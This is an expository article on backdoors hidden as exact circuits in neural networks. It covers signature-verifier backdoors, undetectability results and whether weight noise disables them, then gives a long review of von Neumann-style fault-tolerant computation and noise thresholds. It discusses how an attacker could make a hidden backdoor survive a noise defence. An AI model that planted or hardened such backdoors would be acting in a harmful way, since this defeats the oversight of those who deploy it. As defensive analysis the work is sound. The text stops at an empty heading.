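# Fault-tolerant computation and noise-robust hidden circuits in neural networks

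## What is a hidden exact circuit, and why might weight noise disable it?

A backdoor in a neural network is a mechanism that changes the network's output only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most backdoors in the research literature come from training. An attacker adds mislabelled examples to the training data, and the network learns to associate the trigger with the wrong label. An attacker can also build a backdoor without training. They take a small program, such as a password check, work out which weights make a group of neurons compute it, and add those neurons alongside the ones in an ordinary trained network, called the host network. The added neurons form a hidden circuit.

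A host network such as an image classifier will usually give nearly the same answers if all its weights shift slightly. The circuit hidden in it computes a fixed Boolean function exactly, so one wrong bit along the way can make the result worthless. A simple defence would therefore be to disturb every weight a little, without looking for a backdoor, and hope that the circuit breaks before the host network does. An attacker would naturally respond with methods from the theory of reliable computation with unreliable parts, which John von Neumann began in 1952.

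### Logic gates made of neurons

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Each gate reads some bits and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, and a gate's fan-in is the number of inputs it reads. AND, OR and NOT gates are enough to build every Boolean function.

A threshold gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise. The perceptron, an early model of an artificial neuron, works the same way. With suitable weights, a threshold gate can act as any of the basic logic gates. The Repeat gate in the table below copies a bit to the next layer, which a layered network needs when a later gate uses an earlier result.

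| Gate | Weights | Sums that should give 0 | Sums that should give 1 | Threshold halfway between | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| NOT | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repeat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A gate's margin is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold over all inputs it must handle. The margin matters little in a proof that assumes exact weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives its AND neuron a threshold of 2, so two inputs of 1 land exactly on the threshold. The gate is correct, but its margin is zero, and even a slight decrease in either weight flips the answer. With a threshold of 1.5, the gate still computes AND and has room for error on both sides.

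Neurons can be wired together to compute larger functions. The exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, takes three neurons in two layers. The first layer has an OR neuron and an AND neuron, and the second has a neuron that subtracts the AND output from the OR output and fires if the difference is at least 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues state a general lemma that, for any Boolean circuit of constant fan-in and depth d, some perceptron network of depth d computes the same function.

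Modern networks mostly use a different neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. On exact bits, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes AND. But a ReLU can pass input errors on to the next layer. If x is 1.1 instead of 1 and y is 1, the output is 1.1. A pair of ReLUs can remove such errors. If s is the weighted sum and t is the threshold, the difference ReLU(4(s − t) + 0.5) − ReLU(4(s − t) − 0.5) is exactly 0 when s is at least 0.125 below t, is exactly 1 when s is at least 0.125 above t, and rises linearly in between. For the gates in the table, this removes any error of up to 0.375 in the sum, provided that the two ReLUs are exact. A ReLU network can therefore reproduce a threshold circuit with about two neurons per gate.

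### A signature check beside the classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed the best-known design for a hidden exact circuit. In their running example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm wants to be able to force approval of any application by altering it very slightly, without the bank noticing anything odd about the model.

The hidden circuit begins with a simple checksum. The firm divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. The circuit computes the parity of the signs in each group with a chain of exclusive-ors, and accepts only if all n parities match the secret string. A given input passes by accident with probability 2^(−n), but the firm can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group. A final gate, a multiplexer, outputs the host network's answer if the check fails and an answer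 the firm has encoded in one further coordinate if it succeeds.

The checksum is weak because anyone who reads the secret string from the weights, or who collects enough triggered inputs, can produce triggers too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature scheme, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. A secret signing key produces a signature for a message. A public verification key, the only one stored in the network, lets anyone check the signature but gives no practical help in forging one.

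In their construction, an input has the form (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the data, y is a single bit and σ is a field that can hold a signature. The backdoored model outputs (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and otherwise outputs h(w, y, σ), where h is the host network. To trigger the backdoor, the firm chooses y, signs (w, y) and writes both y and the signature into the input. This changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature.

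Two guarantees can be proved, assuming that nobody can forge signatures efficiently. The first is black-box undetectability, which means that no efficient test that only queries the model can tell it from a clean one. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and a tester without the signing key cannot produce such an input. Having the weights does not help the tester produce one, because they contain only the verification key. The second guarantee is non-replicability, which means that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Each signature fits only the message that the firm signed, so copying it into a different application fails the check.

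Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) applied a version of this to image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixels and ran a signature verifier as a separate block in parallel with a ResNet-18 network. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the clean model's accuracy was 92.26%. The backdoored model's accuracy was 92.29% with a signature in the wrong place and 0.80% with a valid one.

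White-box undetectability is a much stronger property, which requires that no efficient test can tell the model from a clean one even when given all its weights. The signature backdoor does not have it. Its gates need particular weights and wiring, and ordinary training would not be expected to produce a signature verifier, so someone could find the circuit by reading the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that inspecting the model may reveal the backdoor, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) calls the verification logic easy to discover. That judgement seems right for a verifier laid out gate by gate, but less obviously right for the other version that Goldwasser and colleagues sketch, a four-layer network based on lattice problems. They think this version looks more like a trained network, though they could not prove that it is undetectable.

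White-box undetectable backdoors exist under special conditions. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for networks with random first-layer features by tampering only with the random numbers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks with a compressing random first layer. Neither construction needs an exact circuit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves both white-box undetectability and non-replicability, provided that the honest developer would also have obfuscated the network before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that its workings are very hard to understand.

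### One wrong bit

A signature check accepts only if nearly every step inside it is correct. Common signature schemes pass the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Designers of hash functions use many rounds of mixing to keep the output from revealing anything about the input, so changing one input bit flips about half of the output bits. Similarly, if one gate in an early round outputs a 1 instead of a 0, the later rounds spread the error across the whole string, and the chance that the result still matches the signature is negligible. Even an error in the last round that changes only one output bit causes a mismatch.

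The failure is silent because, when the check rejects, the multiplexer passes on the host network's answer and the damaged model behaves like a clean one. Ngo and colleagues saw the same behavior when they changed the input: a single wrong pixel stopped the trigger from working, and accuracy stayed at its normal level. Their experiment damaged the signature and not the verifier, so it shows how strict the check is but is only indirect evidence of what a faulty gate would do. A few gates near the output, a tiny fraction of a large circuit, can also fail the opposite way. If the gate that reports "valid" sticks at 1, the hidden circuit overrides the host network on every input, and the loss of accuracy is obvious.

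The lattice scheme is a partial exception. A signature is valid if it satisfies a set of n linear equations modulo a number q, and forgers cannot find even approximate solutions. The verifier can therefore accept any answer that comes within αq of satisfying each equation, with α below one half, so small errors in its sums do no harm, but wrong bits still do. Suppose that one neuron in the first layer outputs 1 instead of 0, and that the coefficients of the equations are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each equation then shifts by a random amount and stays within tolerance with probability about 2α. All n equations stay within tolerance with probability about (2α)^n, which is 2^(−100) when α = 1/4 and n = 100.

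Suppose a hidden circuit has 100,000 gates, a size chosen for illustration, and each gate errs independently with probability p while the circuit processes a valid trigger. The probability that all the gates are correct is (1 − p)^100,000, which is about 90% at p = 0.000001 and about 37% at p = 0.00001. At p = 0.0001, ten gates err on average, and the chance that none do is roughly 1 in 22,000. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive 99 times out of 100 needs gates that err no more than about once in ten million.

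This calculation overstates the effect of errors because it assumes that every one matters. An AND gate that already has a 0 on one input outputs 0 even if the other input is wrong, so some errors have no effect. The figures are therefore lower limits on survival. They are probably close for a signature check, since most errors inside a hash function change its output. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a shallow form of the check in which the signature includes a full record of the verification. The circuit tests every step of that record separately and takes the AND of all the results. A valid trigger should make every result 1, so a single false 0 causes the circuit to reject it.

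The independence assumption also needs care, because an error in a weight is fixed and affects every later use of the gate, rather than being drawn anew each time. With fixed errors, the 90% is the share of noisy networks in which a given trigger still works, not the share of attempts that succeed in one network. A disturbed two-input gate may also fail on only one of its four input patterns, so a damaged circuit might reject one valid signature and accept another. An attacker who can query the model could then sign several messages and see which works.

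### How much noise the defender can afford

Weight noise means random errors that someone adds to a network's weights once and leaves in place. Quantization means rounding the weights to a small set of values, which developers do to save memory, not to disable backdoors. Four bits allow 16 values, and if these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight in that range by at most 0.067. Unlike weight noise, rounding is not random, and it may leave a hidden circuit unchanged because weights of exactly 1 and −1, like those in the table above, are already among the 16 values.

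Goldwasser and colleagues don't analyse either of these countermeasures. They do consider noise on the input, and note that an error-correcting code could make the trigger resistant to a limited amount of it. Such a code protects the signature in the input, but not the gates that check it.

They also find that the hidden circuit barely changes if a client trains the delivered model a little further. The check outputs 0 on every input without a valid signature, and small changes to its weights do not alter that. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so it leaves these weights where they are. Ngo and colleagues similarly prove that a watermark built on the same design survives any change to the classifier's parameters, but their proof assumes that the verifier stays unchanged. Weight noise violates that assumption because it reaches all weights alike,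 including those with no effect on ordinary inputs. A broken verifier and an intact one both output 0 on ordinary data, so further training will not repair a broken circuit either, which favours the defender.

A defender can add weight noise only up to the noise budget, which is the largest amount that leaves the host network's ordinary performance acceptable. Eggen and colleagues measured a noise budget when they tested their own backdoor, which works through a direction in the network's internal activations rather than an exact circuit. They added Gaussian noise to the parameters, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 5, and allowed at most a 5% loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The 5% limit is a choice, and a hospital might accept only a smaller loss. A defender who retrains the host network after adding the noise may be able to add more, because retraining can restore the host's performance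 but not the hidden circuit.

The hidden circuit therefore only has to tolerate as much noise as the host network does, because a defender who adds more ruins the network along with the backdoor. The construction of Kalavasis and colleagues is an extreme case because it converts the whole network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates that circuit, and converts the result back into neurons. The host network's own function then also runs on exact gates, so noise that breaks the backdoor would presumably break the model too. An ordinary trained network tolerates far more noise, so a circuit hidden inside it has to withstand more.

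## How did von Neumann build reliable circuits from unreliable gates?

John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) records five lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology that January. Computers of the time ran on unreliable vacuum tubes. He asked whether an engineer with only unreliable gates can build a circuit that gives the right answer with high probability, however large the circuit is.

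In von Neumann's model, every gate has the same probability e of outputting the wrong bit each time it operates, regardless of its inputs and what the other gates do. These errors are fresh each time, unlike the fixed errors that weight noise causes, so a gate that has just failed is no more likely than any other to fail the next time. The model doesn't need to treat values of e above one half separately, because a gate that is wrong more than half the time can be used as a gate for the opposite function.

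Without protection, errors accumulate along a chain of gates. If a correct bit passes through a row of s Repeat gates, it comes out correct with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2e)^s. With e = 0.01, this is 57% after 100 gates and 50.1% after 300, when the output reveals almost nothing about the input. Von Neumann derived the same formula for a one-gate memory that feeds its output back into itself. He thought the danger that results would become irrelevant to the question was greater than the danger that they would be incorrect.

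Von Neumann also noted a lower limit on a circuit's error rate. If a circuit delivers its answer on a single line, the last gate can corrupt that answer however much redundancy comes before it, so the answer is wrong with probability at least e, the error probability of a single gate.

### Voting on three copies

A majority gate reads three bits and outputs the value that at least two of them share. It is a threshold gate with three weights of 1, a threshold of 1.5 and a margin of 0.5. Suppose three copies of a circuit compute the same bit, and each copy is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. Exactly two copies are wrong with probability 3h²(1 − h), and all three are wrong with probability h³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability T = 3h² − 2h³.

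The majority gate can fail too. Its output is wrong if the wrong copies win and the gate works, or if the right copies win and the gate fails. The probability of a wrong output is (1 − e)T + e(1 − T), which simplifies to:

new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³)

An engineer can repeat the step by building the whole voted circuit three times and voting again. Each round triples the number of copies of the original circuit. The table shows how the error changes with each round when each original copy is wrong 30% of the time.

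| Rounds of voting | e = 0.05 | e = 0.10 | e = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.273 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.246 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.222 | 0.371 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.200 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.183 | 0.400 |
| Limit | 0.059 | 0.146 | 0.500 |

The change in behavior comes at e = 1/6. To see why, write h = 1/2 − a, where a is the copies' advantage over a coin toss. The formula then becomes:

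new a = (1 − 2e)(1.5a − 2a³)

Voting multiplies a small advantage by almost 1.5, and the gate's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2e. For the advantage to grow, 1.5(1 − 2e) must exceed 1, which requires e to be below 1/6. At or above 1/6, every round shrinks the advantage, and even copies that start perfect drift towards an error of 1/2. Below 1/6, any starting error under 1/2 leads to the same final error, which is close to e + 3e² when e is small.

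Voting works for small e, as the table shows, even though the voters are as unreliable as the other gates. A faulty voter adds an error of about e, but the next vote removes most of it. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared the problem of faulty voters to the old question of who will watch the watchman, since a vote taken by faulty gates seems to need another vote to check it.

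### Triplicating a whole circuit

The calculation so far applies to a gate whose three inputs should all be equal. Gates that perform the computation combine different bits, so one wrong input can make the output wrong. If each input is wrong with probability at most h, the output may be wrong with probability up to e + 3h. The error probability can therefore roughly triple in each layer of computation, and a vote has to reduce it before the next layer.

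Von Neumann's proof builds the reliable circuit layer by layer from majority gates. A majority gate with one input held at 0 computes AND, and with one input held at 1 it computes OR. It cannot compute NOT, so he carried every bit on two lines, one for the bit and one for its opposite, and swapped the lines wherever the original circuit had a NOT.

Von Neumann assumes he already has a reliable version of everything before the last layer, with each output wrong with probability at most h. He builds three copies of this version, takes a majority vote on each output and feeds the results into the last layer. If each gate fails with probability e = 0.0041 and h = 0.02, the vote lowers the error from 2% to 0.53%, and the last gate raises it to at most 1.99%. Since the error is still below 2%, he can repeat the step for circuits of any depth.

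A suitable h exists only if e is below 0.0073, which is much stricter than e < 1/6. Von Neumann did not consider 0.0073 fundamental, because extra rounds of voting between layers would raise this limit. Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, gave a neater proof using a circuit that alternates "computing steps" with "correcting steps". He used minority gates, which output the opposite of the majority. When the three inputs should differ, the two that should agree determine the output, so he needed to count only the errors in those two. This raises the limit on e to about 0.016. In both proofs the circuit becomes about twice as deep.

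The number of gates is a far bigger problem than the depth. Each layer triples all the circuitry before it, so a circuit of depth d can grow by a factor of about 3^d. Von Neumann's example was d = 160, which he did not consider excessive for an ordinary calculation. The factor is then about 2 × 10^76, more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe, and he called the procedure "impractical".

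Triplication needs fewer copies in a shallow circuit, but still too many for a sizable hidden circuit. In Goldwasser and colleagues' shallow signature check, combining 100,000 test results with two-input AND gates takes 17 layers, so triplication would require 3^17 copies of each test, or about 129 million.

### Bundles, executive stages and restoring stages

Von Neumann's other method, multiplexing, avoids both the exponential growth and the lower limit of e by carrying each bit on a bundle of N lines from beginning to end. The bundle stands for 1 if nearly all its lines are 1, and for 0 if nearly all are 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

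Von Neumann did his calculations for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Every Boolean function can be built from NAND gates alone. To multiplex one NAND gate, he replaced it with an executive stage of N NAND gates in parallel. Each gate reads one line from each of the two input bundles and produces one line of the output bundle.

The executive stage computes the right function but lets errors accumulate. If both input bundles stand for 1 and 7% of the lines in each are wrong, a gate receives two correct inputs with probability 0.93², or 86.5%. About 13.5% of the output lines are therefore wrong, even if every gate works perfectly. After a few such stages, nobody could tell what the bundle stands for.

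A restoring stage reverses this. The simplest version splits each line of the bundle into three, shuffles the resulting 3N lines and feeds them in threes into N majority gates. If a fraction h of the lines was wrong before, a fraction of about 3h² − 2h³ is wrong afterwards, by the same calculation as for three copies, so the 13.5% falls to 5.0%. The stage moves the bundle towards whichever value most of its lines already have, so it needs no information about which value is correct.

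NAND gates can do the same job. The engineer splits each line into two, shuffles the lines and feeds them in pairs into N NAND gates. A NAND gate that reads the same bit twice outputs its opposite, so the restoring stage consists of two such layers in a row. In total, each original gate becomes 3N gates in three layers. With e = 0.005 and 7% of the lines wrong in two bundles that stand for 1, von Neumann's formulas give these averages:

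| Point in the circuit | Wrong lines |
|---|---|
| Input bundles | 7.0% |
| After the executive stage | 13.9% |
| After the first restoring layer | 2.4% |
| After the second restoring layer | 5.2% |

The bundle leaves with fewer wrong lines than the inputs had, so the next gate can start from the same position.

The shuffle is essential because it sends the three copies of each line to different majority gates, so each gate receives three lines whose errors have separate causes. Without it, all three copies would enter the same gate, which would output that line's value and correct nothing. The engineer chooses one arrangement at random when designing the circuit and wires it in permanently. In a neural network, the shuffle would add no neurons because it affects only which neurons feed which.

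Von Neumann thought that most complicated shuffles would be good enough, but he did not prove this for any particular one. He suggested, only as a plausible guess, numbering the lines in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front. He also warned that, in circuits with feedback, a bad arrangement could return an error to the gate that produced it, so the machine would keep repeating its errors.

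How the shuffle is modeled also affects calculations for small bundles. *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for PRISM, a program that computes exact probabilities in random systems, corrects a 2002 analysis by Han and Jonker. They had chosen each gate's inputs at random from the whole bundle, so several gates could receive the same wrong line, whereas a true shuffle uses every line exactly once. The two models give noticeably different results for bundles of 20 lines, and the difference shrinks as the bundles grow.

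### How many lines a bundle needs

Von Neumann found that the best cutoffs were 7% and 93%. A bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its lines are 1, and for 0 if at most 7% are. With these cutoffs, the method works only if e is below 0.0107, a figure von Neumann reported without giving the full calculation. Above that, the chance of a malfunction stays above some fixed value no matter how many lines the bundle has. Other designs tolerate a higher e.

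Below the limit, bundles must be large because the number of wrong lines varies by chance. At e = 0.005, an average of 5.2% of the lines are wrong after restoration, close to the 7% cutoff. Von Neumann estimated that the cutoff lies 0.062√N standard deviations above the average for a bundle of N lines. That is about 2 standard deviations for 1,000 lines and 6.2 for 10,000. The probability that chance pushes a bundle past the cutoff therefore falls very quickly as N grows.

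| Lines in a bundle (N) | Probability of malfunction, von Neumann's value | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^(−2) | 2.98 × 10^(−2) |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^(−3) | 3.08 × 10^(−3) |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^(−6) | 6.10 × 10^(−6) |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 2.90 × 10^(−10) |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^(−19) | 9.20 × 10^(−19) |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^(−23) | 5.52 × 10^(−23) |

The recomputed values come from an editor's note in a 2010 version of the lectures, which Michael Godfrey of Stanford University prepared. The note points out that one of von Neumann's approximate formulas is wrong, and that his table does not quite match his more exact formula. His values are too optimistic by a factor of up to about 4.6. The error matters little in practice, because a few hundred extra lines make up for it.

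To illustrate the table, von Neumann imagined a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every 5 microseconds on average. He wanted it to run for eight hours between errors. The tubes operate about 1.4 × 10^13 times in that period, so each multiplexed operation can fail with a probability of about 7 × 10^(−14). He interpolated between rows of his table to get N = 14,000. The recomputed values give about 14,200.

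The machine then needs 3N, or 42,000, tubes for each tube in the original design, about 105 million in total. Von Neumann accepted that this was impractical with the technology of his day. Shannon put the redundancy needed for an error of 10^(−20) at 60,000 to 1. This is slightly optimistic, since the table gives an error a few dozen times larger for the corresponding 20,000 lines.

Once the bundles are this large, adding relatively few lines makes the computer much more reliable. With 25% more lines, the imagined computer would make errors about 1,600 times less often. Every additional 1,200 lines or so cut the probability of malfunction by about a factor of ten. Von Neumann also considered a system as large as the human brain, with 10^13 components that each operate ten times a second. Bundles of only 28,000 lines would still be enough for it to run 10,000 years between serious errors.

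To multiplex a circuit, an engineer divides the acceptable probability of failure by the number of gate operations the circuit performs, then looks up the bundle size N that achieves the resulting failure probability per operation. N grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, and depth matters only because deeper circuits usually perform more of them. Von Neumann's argument for this was partly heuristic, but Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved it rigorously, as Pippenger recounts.

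### Smaller bundles of majority gates

The bundles in these examples are large in part because e = 0.005 is almost half of the 0.0107 limit. Gates that fail less often can work with much smaller bundles, but von Neumann's calculations are unreliable for small bundles because they assume that N is large. In *Majority Multiplexing* (2005), Roy and Beiu replaced his approximations with exact counts of all the ways in which wrong lines can meet in a gate. They were interested in electronic components a few nanometres across, for which a redundancy factor in the thousands would be far too high. The redundancy factor is the size of the fault-tolerant circuit divided by the size of the error-free circuit it replaces.

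They used three-input majority gates instead of NAND gates. A majority gate does not invert its input, so one restoring layer is enough, and each original gate becomes 2N gates instead of 3N. The limit on e also rises, from 0.0107 to 0.0197.

Roy and Beiu also tried restoring less often. A restoring stage made of faulty gates adds its own errors, and when the bundle has few wrong lines, it may add more than it removes. The stage also uses gates that could have widened the bundle. They therefore tried restoring only after every k-th stage of computation, which makes the redundancy factor N + N/k.

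They tested the designs on a hypothetical chip with 10^12 devices, such as transistors, divided into units that each perform ten computations in sequence. They asked how often a device could fail while the whole chip still had a 90% chance of a correct result in one clock cycle. In their model, a majority gate contains four devices, so its error rate is about four times the figure in the table.

| Redundancy factor | Allowed device failure rate, restoring after every stage | Allowed rate, best design | Best design |
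|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^(−11) | 7.8 × 10^(−8) | 3 lines, no restoring |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^(−11) | 9.0 × 10^(−7) | 5 lines, no restoring |
| 7 | 3.8 × 10^(−7) | 3.0 × 10^(−6) | 7 lines, no restoring |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10^(−6) | 1.6 × 10^(−5) | 9 lines, restoring once in ten stages |

The very large improvement in the first two rows is partly an artefact of the comparison. A design with a restoring layer at every stage needs a redundancy factor of 6 to use bundles of three lines, so at factors of 3 and 5 it has only a single line and no real protection. The improvements at redundancy factors of 7 and 10, which are 8-fold and 8.4-fold, are a fairer measure. Above a redundancy factor of 10, skipping restoring stages makes little difference.

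Two features of the test favour small bundles. The units are only ten computations deep, so errors have little time to build up, and a deeper circuit would have to restore more often. Roy and Beiu also assume that a perfectly reliable circuit takes the final vote that reduces the bundle to a single bit. A hidden circuit also has to reduce a bundle to a single bit to signal to the multiplexer whether a signature is valid, but the neurons taking that vote would have weights as noisy as the rest.

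### Unequal and dependent errors

Von Neumann called his error model unrealistic. He pointed out that a NAND gate might fail more often when both inputs are 1 than when only one is, and that its error rate might change with time or with its past inputs. Some gates would also fail more often than others. All of these except the changes over time apply to neurons with noisy weights. He described a more realistic model, in which errors may depend on each other and on the state of the circuit as long as no gate's error probability ever exceeds e, but he did not attempt the calculations for it.

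Unequal error rates are the easier problem. If errors are still independent and e is the error rate of the worst gate, every bound in the triplication proof still holds, because replacing a gate with a more reliable one never raises the bound.

Majority voting can increase the error if the copies' errors are dependent. In the extreme case, all three copies of a circuit always fail together, so the majority is wrong as often as a single copy. The error after the vote is then e + (1 − 2e)h, which is larger than h. With e = 0.0041 and h = 0.02, the vote would lower the error to 0.53% if the copies failed independently, but raise it to 2.4% if they always failed together.

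## How much noise is too much, and how much redundancy is unavoidable?

The limits on e in von Neumann's proofs, such as 0.0073 and 0.0107, apply only to his circuits, and a better design might tolerate more noise. Researchers first worked out how much noise would defeat every possible design in the case of formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. A formula has to recompute an intermediate result for each use, so it can be much larger than an equivalent circuit. But it is easier to analyse, because the inputs to each gate come from separate parts of the formula and their errors are independent.

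"Reliable" has a weak meaning in these theorems. Gates with error rate e allow reliable computation if every Boolean function, however large, can be computed by a formula of such gates whose error probability stays within the same bound below 1/2, such as 49%.

### Exact thresholds for formulas

Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the noise threshold for three-input gates is exactly 1/6. At that error rate, von Neumann's majority vote stops helping, and they showed that no other arrangement of three-input gates tolerates more noise.

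Hajek and Weller's proof reduces computing a function to preserving a single bit. Suppose a function depends on more than 3^(L−1) input bits. Each gate reads only three lines, so at most 3^(L−1) bits can reach the output through fewer than L gates, and at least one bit must pass through L or more. If the other bits are fixed so that the answer depends on this one, the formula must carry it through at least L noisy gates. When e is 1/6 or more, no three-input gate preserves the bit better than a majority gate, so the formula errs at least as often as L rounds of majority voting would. That error tends to 1/2 as L grows. At e = 0.2, it is at least 35% for any function that depends on 82 bits and at least 42% for any that depends on 19,684.

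Below 1/6, voting can preserve a bit, but the formula also has to compute with it. At e = 0.15, repeated voting leaves the bit wrong 31% of the time. If a NAND gate reads two such bits and both should be 1, at least one is wrong 52.5% of the time, so the gate's output is more often wrong than right. Hajek and Weller avoid this by using the third input. Their gate reads one copy of x and two separately computed copies of y, and outputs 1 for the patterns 000, 100, 001 and 011. Its output is wrong at most 45% of the time when each input is wrong 31% of the time, including the gate's own failures. Further voting can then bring the error back to 31%.

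Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to every odd fan-in k. If C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n, the threshold is:

1/2 − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

The formula follows from how often a single vote decides the majority. Suppose k copies of a bit are each correct slightly more than half the time. One copy decides the majority when the other k − 1 split evenly, which happens with probability of about C(k−1, (k−1)/2) / 2^(k−1). With k copies, the vote multiplies their small advantage over chance by k times this probability. The gate's own noise then multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2e. The threshold is the value of e at which the two factors multiply to 1.

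| Fan-in | Factor by which a noiseless majority multiplies a small advantage | Threshold for formulas | Proved upper limit for all circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 0.089 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 0.233 | 0.276 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 0.271 | 0.311 |

More inputs help because the number of votes grows as k, while the chance of an even split falls only as 1/√k. With 101 inputs, the factor is about 8 and the threshold is 0.438. This assumes that gates with more inputs fail no more often, which may be false for neurons because each extra input adds another noisy weight.

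Two-input gates cannot take a majority vote, but they can amplify a difference. If a NAND gate reads two copies of a bit, each equal to 1 with probability p, it outputs 1 with probability 1 − e − (1 − 2e)p². A small change in p therefore changes the output probability by 2(1 − 2e)p times as much, in the opposite direction. For this amplification to continue through many layers, p has to stay near the value that the gate reproduces, where p = 1 − e − (1 − 2e)p². At that value, the amplification factor falls to 1 when e = (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.0886, with p about 0.61.

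Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that this is the threshold for formulas made of NAND gates. Unger, in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that adding any other two-input gates does not raise it. This was hard to prove because a single gate can enlarge the difference between two probabilities even when the noise is above the threshold. In Unger's example, an OR gate with e = 0.1 turns a difference of 0.1 into 0.128. Unger weighted each difference according to how far the line's average is from 1/2, and used this to show that such gains cannot continue.

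Changing the assumptions can raise the two-input limit. In *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023) let each line carry a third value that signals an error, and found that two-input gates then work for any e below 1/6. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) also gives a threshold of 1/6 for formulas with noisy AND gates and perfect exclusive-or gates.

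### When better gates make things worse

The constructions that reach the exact thresholds need every gate to fail with probability exactly e. Hajek and Weller call such gates "reliably unreliable". Their three-input replacement for NAND shows how a more reliable gate can do harm. Suppose again that e = 0.15 and that the copies of y are wrong 31% of the time, but that the gates computing x never fail. If x = 1 and y = 0, the correct output is 1, and the gate produces it only if both copies of y are right. They are both right only 47% of the time, so the output is now wrong more often than right. When the copies of x were less reliable, some of the errors cancelled each other.

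When gates may fail less often than the stated rate, Hajek and Weller could show only that the three-input threshold lies between 0.08415 and 1/6. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that improving some gates can prevent reliable computation in formulas built from two-input gates. At some error rate below 0.0886, reliable computation is possible if every gate has exactly that rate, but almost no function can be computed reliably if an adversary can make some of the gates perfect. Unger did not find the smallest such rate, but it is greater than zero.

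As Unger notes, this result does not apply to a manufacturer who can test gates and use only those with similar error rates. An attacker who plants a hidden circuit is in a worse position, because the defender adds the noise after the circuit is in place and some neurons will be much more fragile than others. For three-input gates, 0.084 is therefore a safer guide than 1/6, although it still assumes that errors are independent.

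### Circuits that reuse their results

An attacker would build a circuit instead of a formula to avoid computing the same values repeatedly. But when one gate's output feeds several others, an error in it reaches all of them, so their errors are no longer independent and the proofs for formulas no longer apply.

The known limits for circuits are weaker. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, showed that k-input formulas fail once e reaches 1/2 − 1/(2k), and Tomás Feder extended this to circuits. Evans and Schulman later lowered the limit to 1/2 − 1/(2√k), which gives the last column of the table. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains their method, which tracks how much information about one input bit survives. A noisy gate passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information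 that reaches it. Each step back from the output multiplies the number of paths by at most k, so if k(1 − 2e)² is less than 1, the total over all paths shrinks with every layer. Adding up the paths doesn't require their errors to be independent, so the method works for circuits too.

Every formula is also a circuit, so the true threshold for circuits lies between the last two columns. Unger conjectured that it equals the threshold for formulas. Tan and Chuang (2023) still describe the extension from formulas to circuits as a conjecture in *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design*.

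Even when noise is far below the threshold, a circuit that gives its answer on one line is wrong at least as often as its last gate fails, which is von Neumann's lower limit of e. Adding another gate to check the answer doesn't remove this limit, because that gate becomes the last one. For a backdoor to work 99% of the time, its final neuron can fail at most 1% of the time, however much redundancy the attacker adds elsewhere.

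### How many extra gates

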